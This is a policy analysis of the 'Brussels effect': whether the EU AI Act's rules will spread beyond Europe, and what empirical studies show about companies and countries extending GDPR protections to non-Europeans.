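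US discrimination law offers some evidence that this can happen. In a 1986 case that Krieger and colleagues describe, a power company in Mississippi said it had denied a woman a promotion under its anti-nepotism policy because her husband also worked there. The woman won after the court found that the company had often not applied the policy to men whose wives worked there, and that the promotion would not have broken the rule as written. Across the whole sample, employees were much more likely to win when a judge examined a policy and found it inadequate. Earlier research that Krieger and colleagues cite found that some structures worked without a lawsuit. Hiring and promotion targets with deadlines, for which employers had to answer to the government, increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training did little.

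Waldman accepts that many companies take their privacy structures seriously and that such structures can help. The interviewer in TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview* is more positive, considering many privacy programmes generally a good thing. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's book, leaves the question of when symbolic structures become effective to future research. The American cases suggest that it helps if an outsider has the power to look and the standard is specific enough for a company to fail it. A lab's model report helps less if it stays confidential, because the applicant's lawyer will never see it.

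The two accounts predict different outcomes after a bad test result. If the documents don't affect the work, vendors will record faults and sell the product unchanged, or their tests will rarely find any. If the documents do change practice, vendors will respond to some findings by making repairs or by delaying or cancelling launches, without a regulator or court ordering them to, and they will also change the versions sold outside Europe. To check this, researchers would need to know when the vendor found the fault and what it decided, and to test the Chicago version before and after.

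The Act exempts hiring tools launched in Europe before 2 December 2027, which will allow a rougher comparison. Researchers could send the same invented applications through the American versions of tools launched shortly before and shortly after that date. If the later tools treated older applicants no better, that would support the paperwork account. A difference would be harder to interpret, because vendors choose their launch dates and those with the worst tools have the most reason to launch before the deadline. For a government that has copied the Act, the corresponding test is whether its AI authority has ever made a company change or withdraw a system.

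## The case that little will spread at all

A third view, unlike the first two, is that neither repaired models nor documentation about them will spread far beyond Europe. Few governments have copied the AI Act. Most of the leading developers it binds are American, and the US government treats EU digital rules as trade barriers. Vendors can make a separate version of most software for Europe. In July 2026 the EU also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems before they had applied to anyone.

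### Few governments have copied the Act

Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank that promotes cooperation between Europe and the United States, found only two countries drafting frameworks similar to the AI Act. They were Canada and Brazil, and both bills had stalled. Peru had passed two AI laws that resembled the EU's, but analysts doubted that it could enforce them. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland had chosen lighter approaches.

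CEPA's count of countries copying the EU law is out of date. Canada's bill has lapsed, which helps the sceptics, but Vietnam and Kazakhstan, which CEPA leaves out, have passed general AI laws. The count also depends on what qualifies as a copy. South Korea's law borrows the EU's language of risk and transparency and requires developers of "high-impact" systems to file a risk review, but CEPA doesn't treat it as an imitation because it requires no outside audit and caps fines at about €21,000.

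CEPA offers several explanations for the weak uptake. The Act combines product-safety checks, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one law, which makes it hard for foreign legislators to reuse. The EU also legislated before international bodies had finished their own work on AI. Many governments expect more benefits than risks from AI, whereas almost all agreed that privacy needed protecting. Finally, much of the cost falls before a product reaches the market. CEPA exaggerates this last point when it writes that start-ups must pay auditors before "launching a single line of code". Most AI systems are not high-risk, and most providers of high-risk systems can do the check themselves. CEPA also accepts that one well-publicised failure could increase uptake, since a government in a hurry would have the EU's text ready to use.

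Governments still borrow from other EU laws. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, took effect only in 2023. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) lists a 2024 British law and a more recent Japanese one as following the DMA's approach, and says that Brazil has fast-tracked a bill. ITIF opposes the DMA and has a reason to present it as spreading, but the British and Japanese laws do exist. If governments copy the EU's competition rules but not its AI rules, the cause is probably the AI Act or its timing rather than a loss of European influence.

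### Foreign products and regional versions

*The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath 2026), also published by ITIF, shows that few of the products concerned are European. Of twelve developers that have probably trained a model above the systemic-risk threshold, seven are American and one is European. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. Nagrath concludes that US companies will bear a disproportionate share of the Act's costs, which could discourage investment and help China catch up.

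Nagrath focuses on fines and gives no estimate of compliance costs. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and projected about $13 billion a year from AI. The Act's highest fine, 7% of turnover, would be nearly $20 billion, more than that AI revenue, but it applies only to banned uses. Breaches of the duties on general-purpose models carry a maximum fine of 3%, or about $8.5 billion. ITIF has also taken a side in the wider dispute, backing US trade action against EU technology rules in *Trump Administration Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026).

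A sceptic can argue from these figures that the EU is regulating an industry it barely has. It has few AI companies of its own to carry its rules abroad, and foreign companies can ask their governments for help. Bradford's theory, however, depends on how much a company sells in Europe, and US labs hold most of the European market, which they could lose. *Winning the AI race while protecting our rights*, an October 2026 opinion article in EUalive, likewise argues that binding rules give Europe leverage even though it produces almost no frontier models.

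The figures are better evidence of a weak effect on Chinese companies. Chinese chatbots have 0.03% of the European market, by Nagrath's count, and only 2% of the German companies that use AI rely on DeepSeek. A Chinese developer with most of its customers in Asia and Africa could leave Europe without losing much business, so its users in Nairobi or Jakarta can expect little from EU law.

Companies that stay in Europe may still comply with its rules only there. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that AI applications are easier to divide by market than the online platforms behind earlier cases of the Brussels effect. A social network loses much of its value if it is split in two, but a software firm can often replace the AI model inside its product without its customers noticing much. Carmakers, software developers and other intermediaries already adapt AI to particular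 buyers, and could adapt it to European rules at the same stage. Governments buy many of the largest systems, such as those for policing or health monitoring, and can write their own specifications.

The argument that little will spread is persuasive for finished applications. A vendor that already sells a German version of its hiring tool can add European checks to that version alone. The argument is less persuasive for the general-purpose model underneath, which is harder to split into regional versions.

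### Pressure from Washington

The US government has threatened tariffs over EU digital rules several times. On 15 December 2025 the EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, said the EU was "going to protect our tech sovereignty", TTNews reports. The next day the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) accused the EU of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives" against American service companies and threatened to retaliate. Its main tool for retaliation is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs on countries whose trade practices the US finds unreasonable or discriminatory.

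On 22 April 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told a House committee that he hoped to see "outcomes" on digital regulation from the EU, South Korea and Australia (The Korea Times, 2026). Twenty-five members of Congress urged President Trump in July to act against EU technology rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). Two days after news of their letter broke, the EU fined Google €890 million under its digital competition rules. On 24 July, Trump announced an investigation into EU trade practices and wrote that the US was not a "PIGGYBANK" for Europe. He predicted a substantial tariff and expected the EU's fines to be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

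The EU has made concessions on other matters. In May 2026 its negotiators provisionally agreed on legislation to remove import duties on US goods. USTR welcomed this but said the EU still had to deal with regulatory barriers covered by a 2025 trade deal, according to Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026). The EU had also narrowed its laws on environmental and human rights standards in supply chains after businesses complained. The US said this did not go far enough, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026).

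The EU has agreed to talk about its digital rules. Greer said in April that the Commission was discussing the DMA with the US "really for the first time ever". But the Google fine came three months later. In November, EU countries objected to a US plan for a wider economic security pact, partly because they feared it would limit their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

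These disputes are mostly about platform rules, fines and digital taxes, and only indirectly about the AI Act. The lawmakers' letter, for instance, concerned the DMA and the Digital Services Act, which governs online content. The proposed tariff in Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) follows an investigation into excess manufacturing capacity, not technology law. The AI Act could easily become a target if the Commission fined an American lab, but so far the evidence of US pressure concerns related laws.

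Pressure may work better on countries that would otherwise imitate the EU. In June 2025 Canada dropped a digital tax hours before it was due to start. *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (St. Louis, 2026) argues that tariff threats pushed governments into trade agreements aimed at many of the policies on USTR's annual list of foreign barriers. St. Louis works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes these agreements. Still, a government with less bargaining power than the EU could reasonably decide that an AI bill isn't worth a tariff. Bradford's argument that foreign governments can do little to stop the Brussels effect applies to companies, not to parliaments facing tariff threats.

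Threats can also harden the EU's position. In *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, Scott (2026) describes Trump's failed attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 as a turning point, after which European politicians became more determined to depend less on the United States. Scott also finds the two sides moving closer on AI governance, though distrust prevents them from cooperating openly.

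### The EU's own retreat

The delay in the Digital Omnibus gives sceptics another argument. A foreign legislator considering EU-style rules for hiring software can see that the EU was not ready to apply them itself, and will have no European results to study until at least 2028. Vendors abroad that had begun to prepare can put the work aside. Crum notes that by mid-2025, pressure from Washington and similar signals from European companies and politicians had led the Commission to consider a pause. The delay therefore looks partly like a concession, although the technical standards were indeed late.

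But the EU postponed only part of the Act. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. According to Uuk, it asked how many there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The companies must answer, but that duty does not itself require them to change anything. The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material. Apart from the changes for machinery, the postponed duties are still law, so a vendor that stops preparing now will have to start again.

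### One experimenter among several

Crum objects to the whole idea of Europe exporting rules to everyone else. The alternative is what Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin call experimentalist governance, which applies when several governments face the same problem and none knows which rules work. They share broad goals, such as safety and innovation, but each chooses its own methods. They watch one another's results and copy what seems to succeed, provided their circumstances are similar enough. Over time their rules may converge, or stay different where the countries differ.

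Suppose the EU requires bias tests for hiring software, Japan relies on voluntary guidance, and an American state lets rejected applicants appeal to a person. If the appeals catch errors that the tests miss, the EU might add a right of appeal. If the tests prove cheap and useful, Japan might require them. The governments would have influenced one another without any of them setting the standard.

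Crum finds signs of this approach in the AI Act itself. The Act mostly sets out procedures instead of fixed standards, and developers keep considerable freedom if they document and justify their choices. EU lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models partway through the legislative process, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Act now has two systems of supervision, and one may prove more useful than the other. National authorities are mainly responsible for high-risk systems, and the AI Office is responsible for models. The European bodies that write technical standards also work closely with their counterparts abroad. Crum expects other countries to copy the bans more readily than the rest of the Act because the bans are specific, whereas Siegmann and Anderljung had more confidence in the high-risk requirements.

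Crum made this argument in August 2025 from the Act's text and the likely shape of the market, so it is a forecast. The Omnibus fits the idea of a law still under revision, but the EU delayed the Act's duties because its own preparations were late, not because another country had found a better rule. A clear case of the EU adopting a foreign AI rule would support the theory more strongly. The theory is also hard to refute, since it allows for both convergence and continued difference. And it fits awkwardly with the claim that little will spread, because if regulators learn from one another, a good safety test could reach Ohio quickly, though not because of the European market's pull.

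Recent EU diplomacy looks more like joint rule-making than one-way export. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models in September 2026. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement. Brussels hopes a weakened Trump and voters' hostility to technology companies will make one easier to reach, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered an opening but would take time.

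The EU is still trying to influence AI abroad, but it has so far failed to win over Trump, who runs US foreign policy. Its search for an agreement also suggests that it does not expect market pressure to be enough.

### Where the three views disagree

The three views lead to different expectations about companies, foreign governments and the EU itself.

| Disputed point | Companies carry the rules abroad | Documents spread without protection | Little spreads |
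|---|---|---|---|
| Company behaviour | One product, built to EU rules, for everyone | The same policies and reports everywhere, with products unchanged | One version for Europe and another for elsewhere |
| Copied law | Governments borrow the EU's text, sometimes because companies lobby for it | Governments pass similar laws but cannot enforce them | Most governments choose lighter rules |
| EU enforcement | Strong enough to make companies change their products | Officials accept documents without testing the systems | Delay and US pressure weaken it |
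| Confining a duty to Europe | Costs more than extending it | Matters less, because the duty changes little even in Europe | Cheap for most software |

Each view could be right about part of the Act, because its duties differ in what they require and in how easily a company can limit them to Europe.

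## Whether companies gave people outside Europe GDPR protection

In spring 2018, weeks before the GDPR began to apply, Google and Facebook rewrote their privacy policies and applied the new versions to users everywhere, including Americans. US law required much less, and the GDPR generally does not cover dealings between an American company and an American customer. Neither company is typical, though supporters of the Brussels effect have often cited both. Researchers have studied what other companies did by reading privacy policies, asking companies for personal data, and recording which outside firms a website contacts when someone opens it.

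### What privacy policies promised

Nearly every large website publishes a privacy policy, so policies are the easiest evidence to collect. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) tracked the policies of 693 websites from late November 2017 to October 2019. The goal was one copy of each policy per week. A script downloaded the policies of 271 sites weekly, and the rest came from archived snapshots, some of which were more than a week apart. The sample included 357 of the most visited websites in the United States, all run by companies outside the EU. The other 336 sites, used for comparison, were from Germany and Britain, which was still in the EU at the time.

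Many of the American sites reacted to the GDPR. Between April and July 2018, about half of them (178) published a policy in which at least a tenth of the text was new. Only 20 had changed their policies that much over the previous winter. But 133 added nothing, and only 66 rewrote their policies as thoroughly as Google and Facebook did. The average American policy grew by 17%, compared with 60% for the average European one.

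New privacy policies did not always give Americans new rights. Pinterest showed Americans a policy that listed rights to see, correct and delete personal data, but the list began "If you're an EEA user", meaning someone in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. WhatsApp explained users' GDPR rights at length on its German site but did not change its American policy until January 2020. Amazon's new European policies suggested that it had stopped tracking customers through email in Europe, but its American policy did not change.

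Software that measures changes in wording would miss a clause like Pinterest's, so human readers checked the policies of 150 American and 96 European sites, comparing the versions in force on 2 April and 1 October 2018. They looked for nine things the GDPR requires, including seven rights that a person can use against the company, and noted whether each applied to everyone, only to Europeans, or to nobody.

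By October, 10 of the 150 American sites (6.7%) met more than half of the nine requirements for American visitors, while 52 (34.7%) did so for Europeans. Fifty-eight sites treated Europeans better. On average, an American site met 1.2 of the nine requirements for Americans and 3.0 for Europeans. The European sites averaged 6.1.

The 6.7% figure slightly understates the GDPR's reach, because 98 of the 150 American sites did not give even Europeans most of these terms and so had little to extend. The 10 sites that gave Americans most of the terms are all among the other 52, since any right that applied to everyone also counted for Europeans. About one in five of the American sites that largely met the GDPR's requirements for Europeans therefore did the same for Americans. Smaller improvements were more common. Forty-four of the 150 sites gave Americans better terms than before on at least one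 point, and 10 gave them worse ones.

*Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) seems to have found the opposite. It compared the policies that companies showed on their American and European websites, and 75% of the companies used the same policy for both. The sample covered 177 firms, according to *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview with the two researchers. The paper also found that many policies for Americans had come to include GDPR-style terms, such as a promise to tell users about a security breach.

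These results conflict less than they seem to, because the same policy can give different rights to different readers. Readers in Ohio and Berlin see the same Pinterest policy, for example, but only those in Berlin can use the rights it lists. A company's policies inside and outside the EU can also be identical because it has not fully complied with the GDPR anywhere. Davis told NYU Law that compliance was imperfect even in the EU, and that many American policies still fell short of the GDPR.

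The samples also differ. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis studied firms with websites for both markets. Frankenreiter started from the sites that Americans visit most, some of which may have had few European customers. For 67 companies, Frankenreiter could compare the American policy directly with the European one. Thirty-three of them added clearly more new text to the European version. The other 34, about half, changed both by similar amounts or changed the American one more. That share is closer to the 75%, though still well below it.

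### What happened when people asked for their data

A policy cannot show whether a company does what it promises. *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests* (Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues, 2021) tested one promise, that people can get a copy of the data a company holds about them. Both EU and Canadian law let people request this copy. In April and May 2018, nine participants in Canada and eight in Europe sent such requests to airlines and social media companies. The participants were the researchers, their colleagues and some acquaintances. The study covered 76 requests to 35 companies, excluding four requests that participants had abandoned.

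The researchers sent the requests just before the GDPR began to apply, but companies had had two years to prepare, and most of the correspondence continued well after that date. They used a lenient standard to class each answer as helpful or restrictive, based on its speed and detail, whether it addressed each question, and how cooperative the staff were. The median time to a substantive answer was 62 days, about twice what the law allowed.

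Twenty companies received requests from both Canada and Europe. All but one were based outside the EU, so the GDPR did not cover how they answered Canadians. Twelve of the 20 gave Canadians and Europeans the same or very similar answers. Of the other eight, four were more helpful to the European and four to the Canadian. Google gave a Canadian a list of the IP addresses used to log in but left it out of its answer to a European, and Microsoft did the reverse. Cathay Pacific cited the GDPR to the European and no law to the Canadians, but sent them all the same kinds of data.

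The differences probably depended on which employee handled the request. The participant's persistence also mattered. A Canadian wrote to a general United Airlines email address, heard nothing and gave up. A European tried a broken web form, a telephone line and a dead email address, and finally got the data by posting a letter to the airline's American headquarters.

To see whether answers had improved, Mahieu and colleagues compared theirs with two studies from 2013.

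| Requests sent from | Companies | Helpful answers, 2013 | Helpful answers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Social media | 1 of 11 (9%) | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| Canada | Airlines | No requests | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| Europe | Social media | 5 of 28 (18%) | 5 of 17 (29%) |
| Europe | Airlines | 4 of 9 (44%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

The rate of helpful answers rose wherever there are two years to compare, but the samples are small. The only Canadian baseline is 11 requests to social media companies in 2013, when one more helpful answer would have doubled the rate to 18%.

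Mahieu and colleagues also ran a regression that allowed for the company, its sector and location, and the participant's persistence. They estimated an 82% probability that answers outside the reach of EU law had improved, and a 91% probability that answers covered by EU law had. In the central estimate, the odds of a helpful answer more than doubled in both groups.

The 82% is the probability that answers improved, whatever the cause. Companies might have improved without the GDPR, for example by building tools that let users download their own data. The researchers reply that answers improved by nearly the same amount for requests inside and outside EU law, so if a general trend explained the improvement, the GDPR would have done nothing for Europeans either. They consider that unlikely, but it is possible, because Europeans already had the right to their data under the EU's older directive.

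Canadians also already had the right under their federal privacy law, which had included it since 2001 and whose wording did not change in any relevant way between the two rounds of requests. They may have gained better compliance with that law, whose regulator could not fine a company for ignoring their requests. That is a benefit, but it does not show that a company would answer someone in a country with no such right. In the study's survey of privacy policies, most of the 35 companies showed Canadians and Europeans the same policy, and mentions of the right to complain to a regulator rose from 9 of 33 policies to 34 of 35. But the survey also gives a reason to doubt that companies would extend rights to people whose own law lacks them, because WeChat, for one, reserved its policy's section on users' rights for EU residents.

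### What websites did with visitors' data

Much of what a company does with personal data is invisible from outside, but outsiders can observe the traffic between a website and the firms that supply it with advertising, visitor statistics, videos and other services. When someone opens a page, the page contacts these firms' servers and can pass on details of the visitor's device. Each firm may reply with a cookie, a small file that lets it recognise the device later.

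In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) used a public archive to count the outside domains that each of 110,706 websites contacted. Their counts run from May 2017 to November 2018, at intervals of about two weeks. They sorted the sites by where the company was based and where its visitors were. About 68,600 had neither a European owner nor an identifiable European audience, so the GDPR should not have applied to them. They then estimated how much the counts fell immediately after the GDPR took effect.

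| Company based in | Audience | Change in outside domains contacted | Change in those that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Even sites that the GDPR did not bind contacted fewer outside domains, but the drop was small and brief. These sites contacted about 15 outside domains on average, so a fall of 2.2% means roughly one fewer domain for every three sites. The number of contacts had been rising for years, and by mid-November 2018 it was well above its level just before the GDPR at these sites.

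Cookie use stayed down longer where the GDPR applied. At sites the GDPR did not bind, it was back to its earlier level by October. Cookie use then fell again in all four groups, around the time that new versions of Safari and Firefox began blocking cookies that follow people from site to site. Peukert and colleagues can only speculate about the cause, but if the browsers were responsible, two American software makers reduced cookie use for people outside Europe after the GDPR's effect there had faded.

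The timing of the first drop suggests that the GDPR caused it, though the researchers had no comparison group of websites that the law could not have influenced. They also considered whether the drop came from the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, which broke in March 2018. Contacts with Facebook's servers did dip in most groups after the scandal, but they fell much further in May, and so did contacts with other firms.

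Some of the sites that the GDPR did not bind may have been acting out of caution. In 2018 it was unclear how far the law reached, and a website could be jointly liable for what an outside firm did with its visitors' data. An owner in Ohio who removed an advertising tracker because the law might apply was trying to obey it, not extend its protection to people it didn't cover. The researchers also had to infer each site's audience from its web address, language and traffic rankings, so they may have misclassified some sites.

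There is also evidence that some companies treated users differently depending on their location. Dabrowski and co-authors, cited by Frankenreiter, found that many websites used cookies differently for visitors inside and outside the EU. Mahieu and colleagues mention that The New York Times stopped targeting advertisements at European readers based on their behaviour but continued to do so elsewhere.

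Even Facebook, the standard example of a company that extended the GDPR to everyone, did not treat all its users alike. In its statement on the new global policy, Facebook said it would use facial recognition only for people who had turned it on. This was true for Europeans, but for many Americans the feature was on automatically.

### Why some companies extended the terms

A company may give Americans European terms for two different reasons, which Frankenreiter argues the literature has often confused. In what Frankenreiter calls a cost-based California effect, the company only wants to avoid the differentiation cost, *D* in the formula for extending a standard. In a voluntary extension, it wants a gain abroad, *B*, for instance by winning customers who worry about privacy.

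Companies' reasons for extending GDPR terms matter politically. If the reason is cost, the EU in effect sets the rules for Americans, even where both the company and its customers would prefer something else. A company that extends the terms voluntarily can stop when they are no longer profitable. The cost mechanism works the same way whatever the rule requires. In ProMarket, Frankenreiter points out that it could bring an American better privacy, but could also lead businesses to censor speech.

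To find out which reason was more common, Frankenreiter took 70 American sites that had strengthened their terms for any of their users between April and October 2018, and checked which gave Americans and Europeans the same rights. If cost were decisive, sites with a large share of European visitors should have been more likely to give both groups the same rights, and so should small sites, because a separate system would hardly be worth building for them.

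Neither prediction held. The share of European visitors made no clear difference, and larger sites were more likely to treat everyone alike. For an online shop with a tenth of its visitors in the EU, the estimated probability of a uniform policy was about 24% at 22 million monthly visits and 40% at 113 million. For a dating or adult site with 22 million monthly visits, it was 81%. Such a site has no obvious difficulty telling Americans from Europeans, but its customers have good reason to care about privacy. Frankenreiter suggests that the largest companies may have adopted uniform policies in the hope of persuading American regulators that no new law was needed.

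Seventy sites across several industries is a small sample, and the estimate for dating sites must rest on only a few of them. Company size may also be a proxy for a physical presence in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that GDPR-style terms for Americans were more common at firms with such a presence, and large firms are more likely to have one. Marotta-Wurgler told NYU Law that it was the strongest predictor they found. The researchers suspect that compliance staff share norms and know-how across borders, so American lawyers take the GDPR more seriously after hearing about it from European colleagues. The law itself may also explain the pattern, because the GDPR covers data use connected with a company's European office even if the processing happens elsewhere, and in 2018 companies could not be sure how broadly courts would apply that rule.

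Marotta-Wurgler and Davis consider their findings consistent with companies being motivated by cost, partly because terms that were cheap to comply with spread more than expensive ones. Frankenreiter doubts that the cost of separating European customers from others mattered much. They can both be right, because some terms, like chatbot notices, are cheap to extend beyond Europe but also cheap to limit to it, so a modest gain in reputation can decide which a company does.

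The evidence on whether the threat of fines mattered is also mixed. Mahieu and colleagues attribute the better answers in Canada to the expectation of enforcement, because the right itself had barely changed in Europe while the fines had grown enormously. Before the GDPR, the maximum fine was between €12,000 and €600,000, depending on the country, according to Peukert and colleagues. However, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found no support for the idea that fear of sanctions explains GDPR terms in American policies.

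The two claims concern different fears. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis considered whether companies might fear that a regulator would apply their American policies to someone in Europe. Mahieu and colleagues have in mind a company that fears a fine, so it builds a system for answering Europeans' requests, then uses it for Canadians because it already exists. They cannot confirm this from their data, since they did not compare companies facing strict and lax regulators. But it would explain why download tools often work in countries whose laws don't require them, while companies often refuse requests for data that the tools leave out and an employee would have to find by hand.

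### Rights on paper and protection in use

Among the most visited sites in the United States, Frankenreiter found that larger ones were more likely to extend GDPR rights to Americans. But the fall in sites' contacts with outside firms came mostly from less popular sites, and Peukert and colleagues found that the world's thousand most visited sites contributed little to it. The companies that promised Americans most were therefore probably not the ones that reduced tracking. A company can let users delete their data on request and still collect as much as before. Mahieu and colleagues saw no sign, in companies' policies or in the answers they received, that companies had changed how they used personal data, though most of these documents were too vague to tell.

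A right to make a request also helps only people who use it. A Canadian who wanted a copy of her data had a somewhat better chance of getting it in 2018, especially if she kept asking. Removing a tracker from a website protects every visitor automatically, but the evidence that people outside Europe gained this kind of protection is weaker. None of the four studies measured whether anyone was better off as a result, for example through fewer leaks or less misuse of their data.

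In this evidence, the GDPR's clearest effect on companies abroad was on their documents. Sceptics expected companies to treat Europeans differently from everyone else, and they were right about most legal rights, which a company can reserve for people in the EU by adding a single sentence. Bradford's account best fits systems that a company builds once and can use for everybody, such as a download tool. Counting websites may understate the GDPR's reach abroad. Frankenreiter notes that four of the five largest online services chose global policies, and those five reach far more people than most of the others in the sample.

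Some of those promises did not last. In April 2018 Airbnb told Americans that they could ask it to erase their personal information. In January 2019 it changed the policy to say that people could have all their data deleted "in certain jurisdictions". Mahieu and colleagues cite a German study in which app makers complied with requests for data more often in March 2018, when the GDPR was in the news, than in 2019.

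US companies' privacy policies from 2020 onward are harder to interpret, because California's own privacy law took effect that January and other states followed. If a US company lets customers delete their data today, the reason may be California's law rather than the GDPR. The measurements by Frankenreiter, by Peukert and colleagues, and by Mahieu and colleagues all ended before 2020, so they avoid this problem but cover only the GDPR's first year or so.

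Voluntary privacy promises can be legally enforced in the United States, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy policy. Facebook's use of facial recognition was one of the complaints that led to its $5 billion settlement with the agency in 2019. Americans therefore gained some protection from a policy that Facebook had written with the GDPR in mind, but only because an American regulator enforced it.

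Before the GDPR took effect, a European subsidiary provided Facebook to people in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East, which could have brought them under the new law. Facebook moved their contracts to a company in the United States, so many users lost that possible protection.

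## Whether countries that copied the GDPR enforce it

Companies can withdraw a voluntary promise, as Airbnb did, but a law binds them until a legislature repeals it. Brazil has its own version of the GDPR, so Brazilians can complain to a Brazilian regulator, whichever Facebook subsidiary runs their accounts. Countries can copy the GDPR this way without Bradford's market mechanism, and Greenleaf ranks such copying among the most significant ways the GDPR has spread.

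How much a copied law protects people depends on whom it covers and whether anyone enforces it. The EU has some influence over both because it can reward countries whose laws it approves.

### How an adequacy decision works

The GDPR restricts sending personal data outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Suppose a German hospital wants a laboratory in Seoul to analyse patient records. Without an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data adequately, the hospital would usually need a special contract with the laboratory and would have to check whether Korean law allows the laboratory to honour it. With a decision, the hospital can send the records as if the laboratory were in France.

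The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that the other country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though the country may achieve this by different means if they work in practice. Article 45 of the GDPR requires the Commission to consider what rights people have over their data, whether they can enforce those rights in court, and how far police and intelligence services can access the data. The country also needs an independent regulator that functions effectively and has adequate enforcement powers.

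The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* sets out how these decisions are made. The Commission proposes a decision, the European Data Protection Board (a body of the EU's national privacy regulators) gives an opinion, and representatives of the EU countries vote. The Commission can then adopt the decision. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents EU governments, can ask the Commission to change or withdraw it if they think the Commission has exceeded its powers.

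Brazil is the latest country whose data protection the EU has judged adequate. *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* (Kanstinger, 2026) reports that the procedure began in September 2025 and that the European Data Protection Board noted how closely Brazilian law followed the GDPR. The Commission adopted its decision on 26 January 2026. *Mutual adequacy between the EU and Brazil* (Digby, Freitas and Eskudlark) records that Brazil's regulator adopted a matching decision about the EU the next day. The European Commission's *Joint press statement* (2026) confirms that the two decisions cover both companies and public bodies. Brazil had passed its general privacy law in 2018, so Brazilians had GDPR-style rights years before the EU's decision.

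The Commission must review each decision periodically and can suspend, amend or withdraw it if protection gets worse. The Court of Justice can also strike a decision down. It struck down two arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because US intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data. The Commission approved a third in 2023, after the US government issued an order to address the court's concerns.

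The Commission has been more lenient. In January 2024 it confirmed all eleven adequacy decisions that predated the GDPR. Campaigners later asked it to reassess Israel, citing the surveillance of Palestinians and the military's use of personal data to select targets. Computer Weekly's *European Commission ignores calls to reassess Israel data adequacy* reports their argument that the Commission would break its own legal standards if it did not.

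### Whose data the new rules protect

An adequacy decision is meant to protect data sent from Europe to another country. That country's own residents may get the same protection, weaker protection or none.

The US arrangement with the EU on data transfers covers only companies that sign up, and only the personal data they receive from Europe. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks the rules, but the arrangement doesn't directly give the company's American customers any new privacy rights.

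Canadians did better because, in their dealings with businesses, they have had the same rights as Europeans from the start. Getting an adequacy decision was a key concern when Canada drafted its 2000 privacy act, according to research that Mahieu and colleagues cite. The act mainly governs the commercial use of personal data, and the Commission's 2001 adequacy decision covers only commercial organisations. The Commission confirmed that decision in 2024 even though Canada's federal privacy regulator still could not impose fines. A country can evidently pass the adequacy test with a regulator much weaker than the EU's own.

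Japan added special rules in 2019 to win its adequacy decision from the European Commission. The rules apply only to "personal data transferred from the EU", according to their official title, reproduced in the Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/419* (2019). They cover sensitive data, people's rights and the transfer of European data to other countries, according to Hunton's *European Commission Adopts Japan Adequacy Decision* (2019). For example, a Japanese company had to treat a record of trade-union membership as sensitive if it came from the EU, but not if it concerned a worker in Osaka.

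Japan has since extended part of this protection to everyone. Its ordinary law used to deny people some rights over data that a company planned to delete within six months. The special rules removed that exception for European data, and a 2020 amendment later removed it for all data. The European Commission (2023) found that Japanese and EU law had "further converged" after this and another amendment. But Japan kept the separate rules for European data and, according to European Commission staff, agreed to add a rule on data in which codes replace people's names.

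South Korea's record is clearer. It too wrote extra rules for European data, and received its adequacy decision in December 2021. The European Commission's *First review of the functioning of the adequacy decision* (2026) reports that Korea has put two of these rules and part of a third into its general privacy law, where they apply to all personal data. They limit data transfers to other countries, narrow an exemption for coded data, and clarify when the regulator can order a company to change its conduct. Korea will repeal the special versions because it no longer needs them.

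The remaining special rules include one on using data only for the purpose it was collected for, and another on telling people when a company got their data from someone else. In 2023, Koreans also gained rights that went beyond the special rules, such as safeguards against automated decisions. The Commission was in close contact with the Korean regulator throughout, but that doesn't prove the EU caused the changes, since Korea's parliament had its own reasons to update the law.

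The review also suggests that no one knows much about compliance. The Commission recommends that the Korean regulator carry out random checks to find breaches of the special rules, which had been binding for more than four years by the time of the review.

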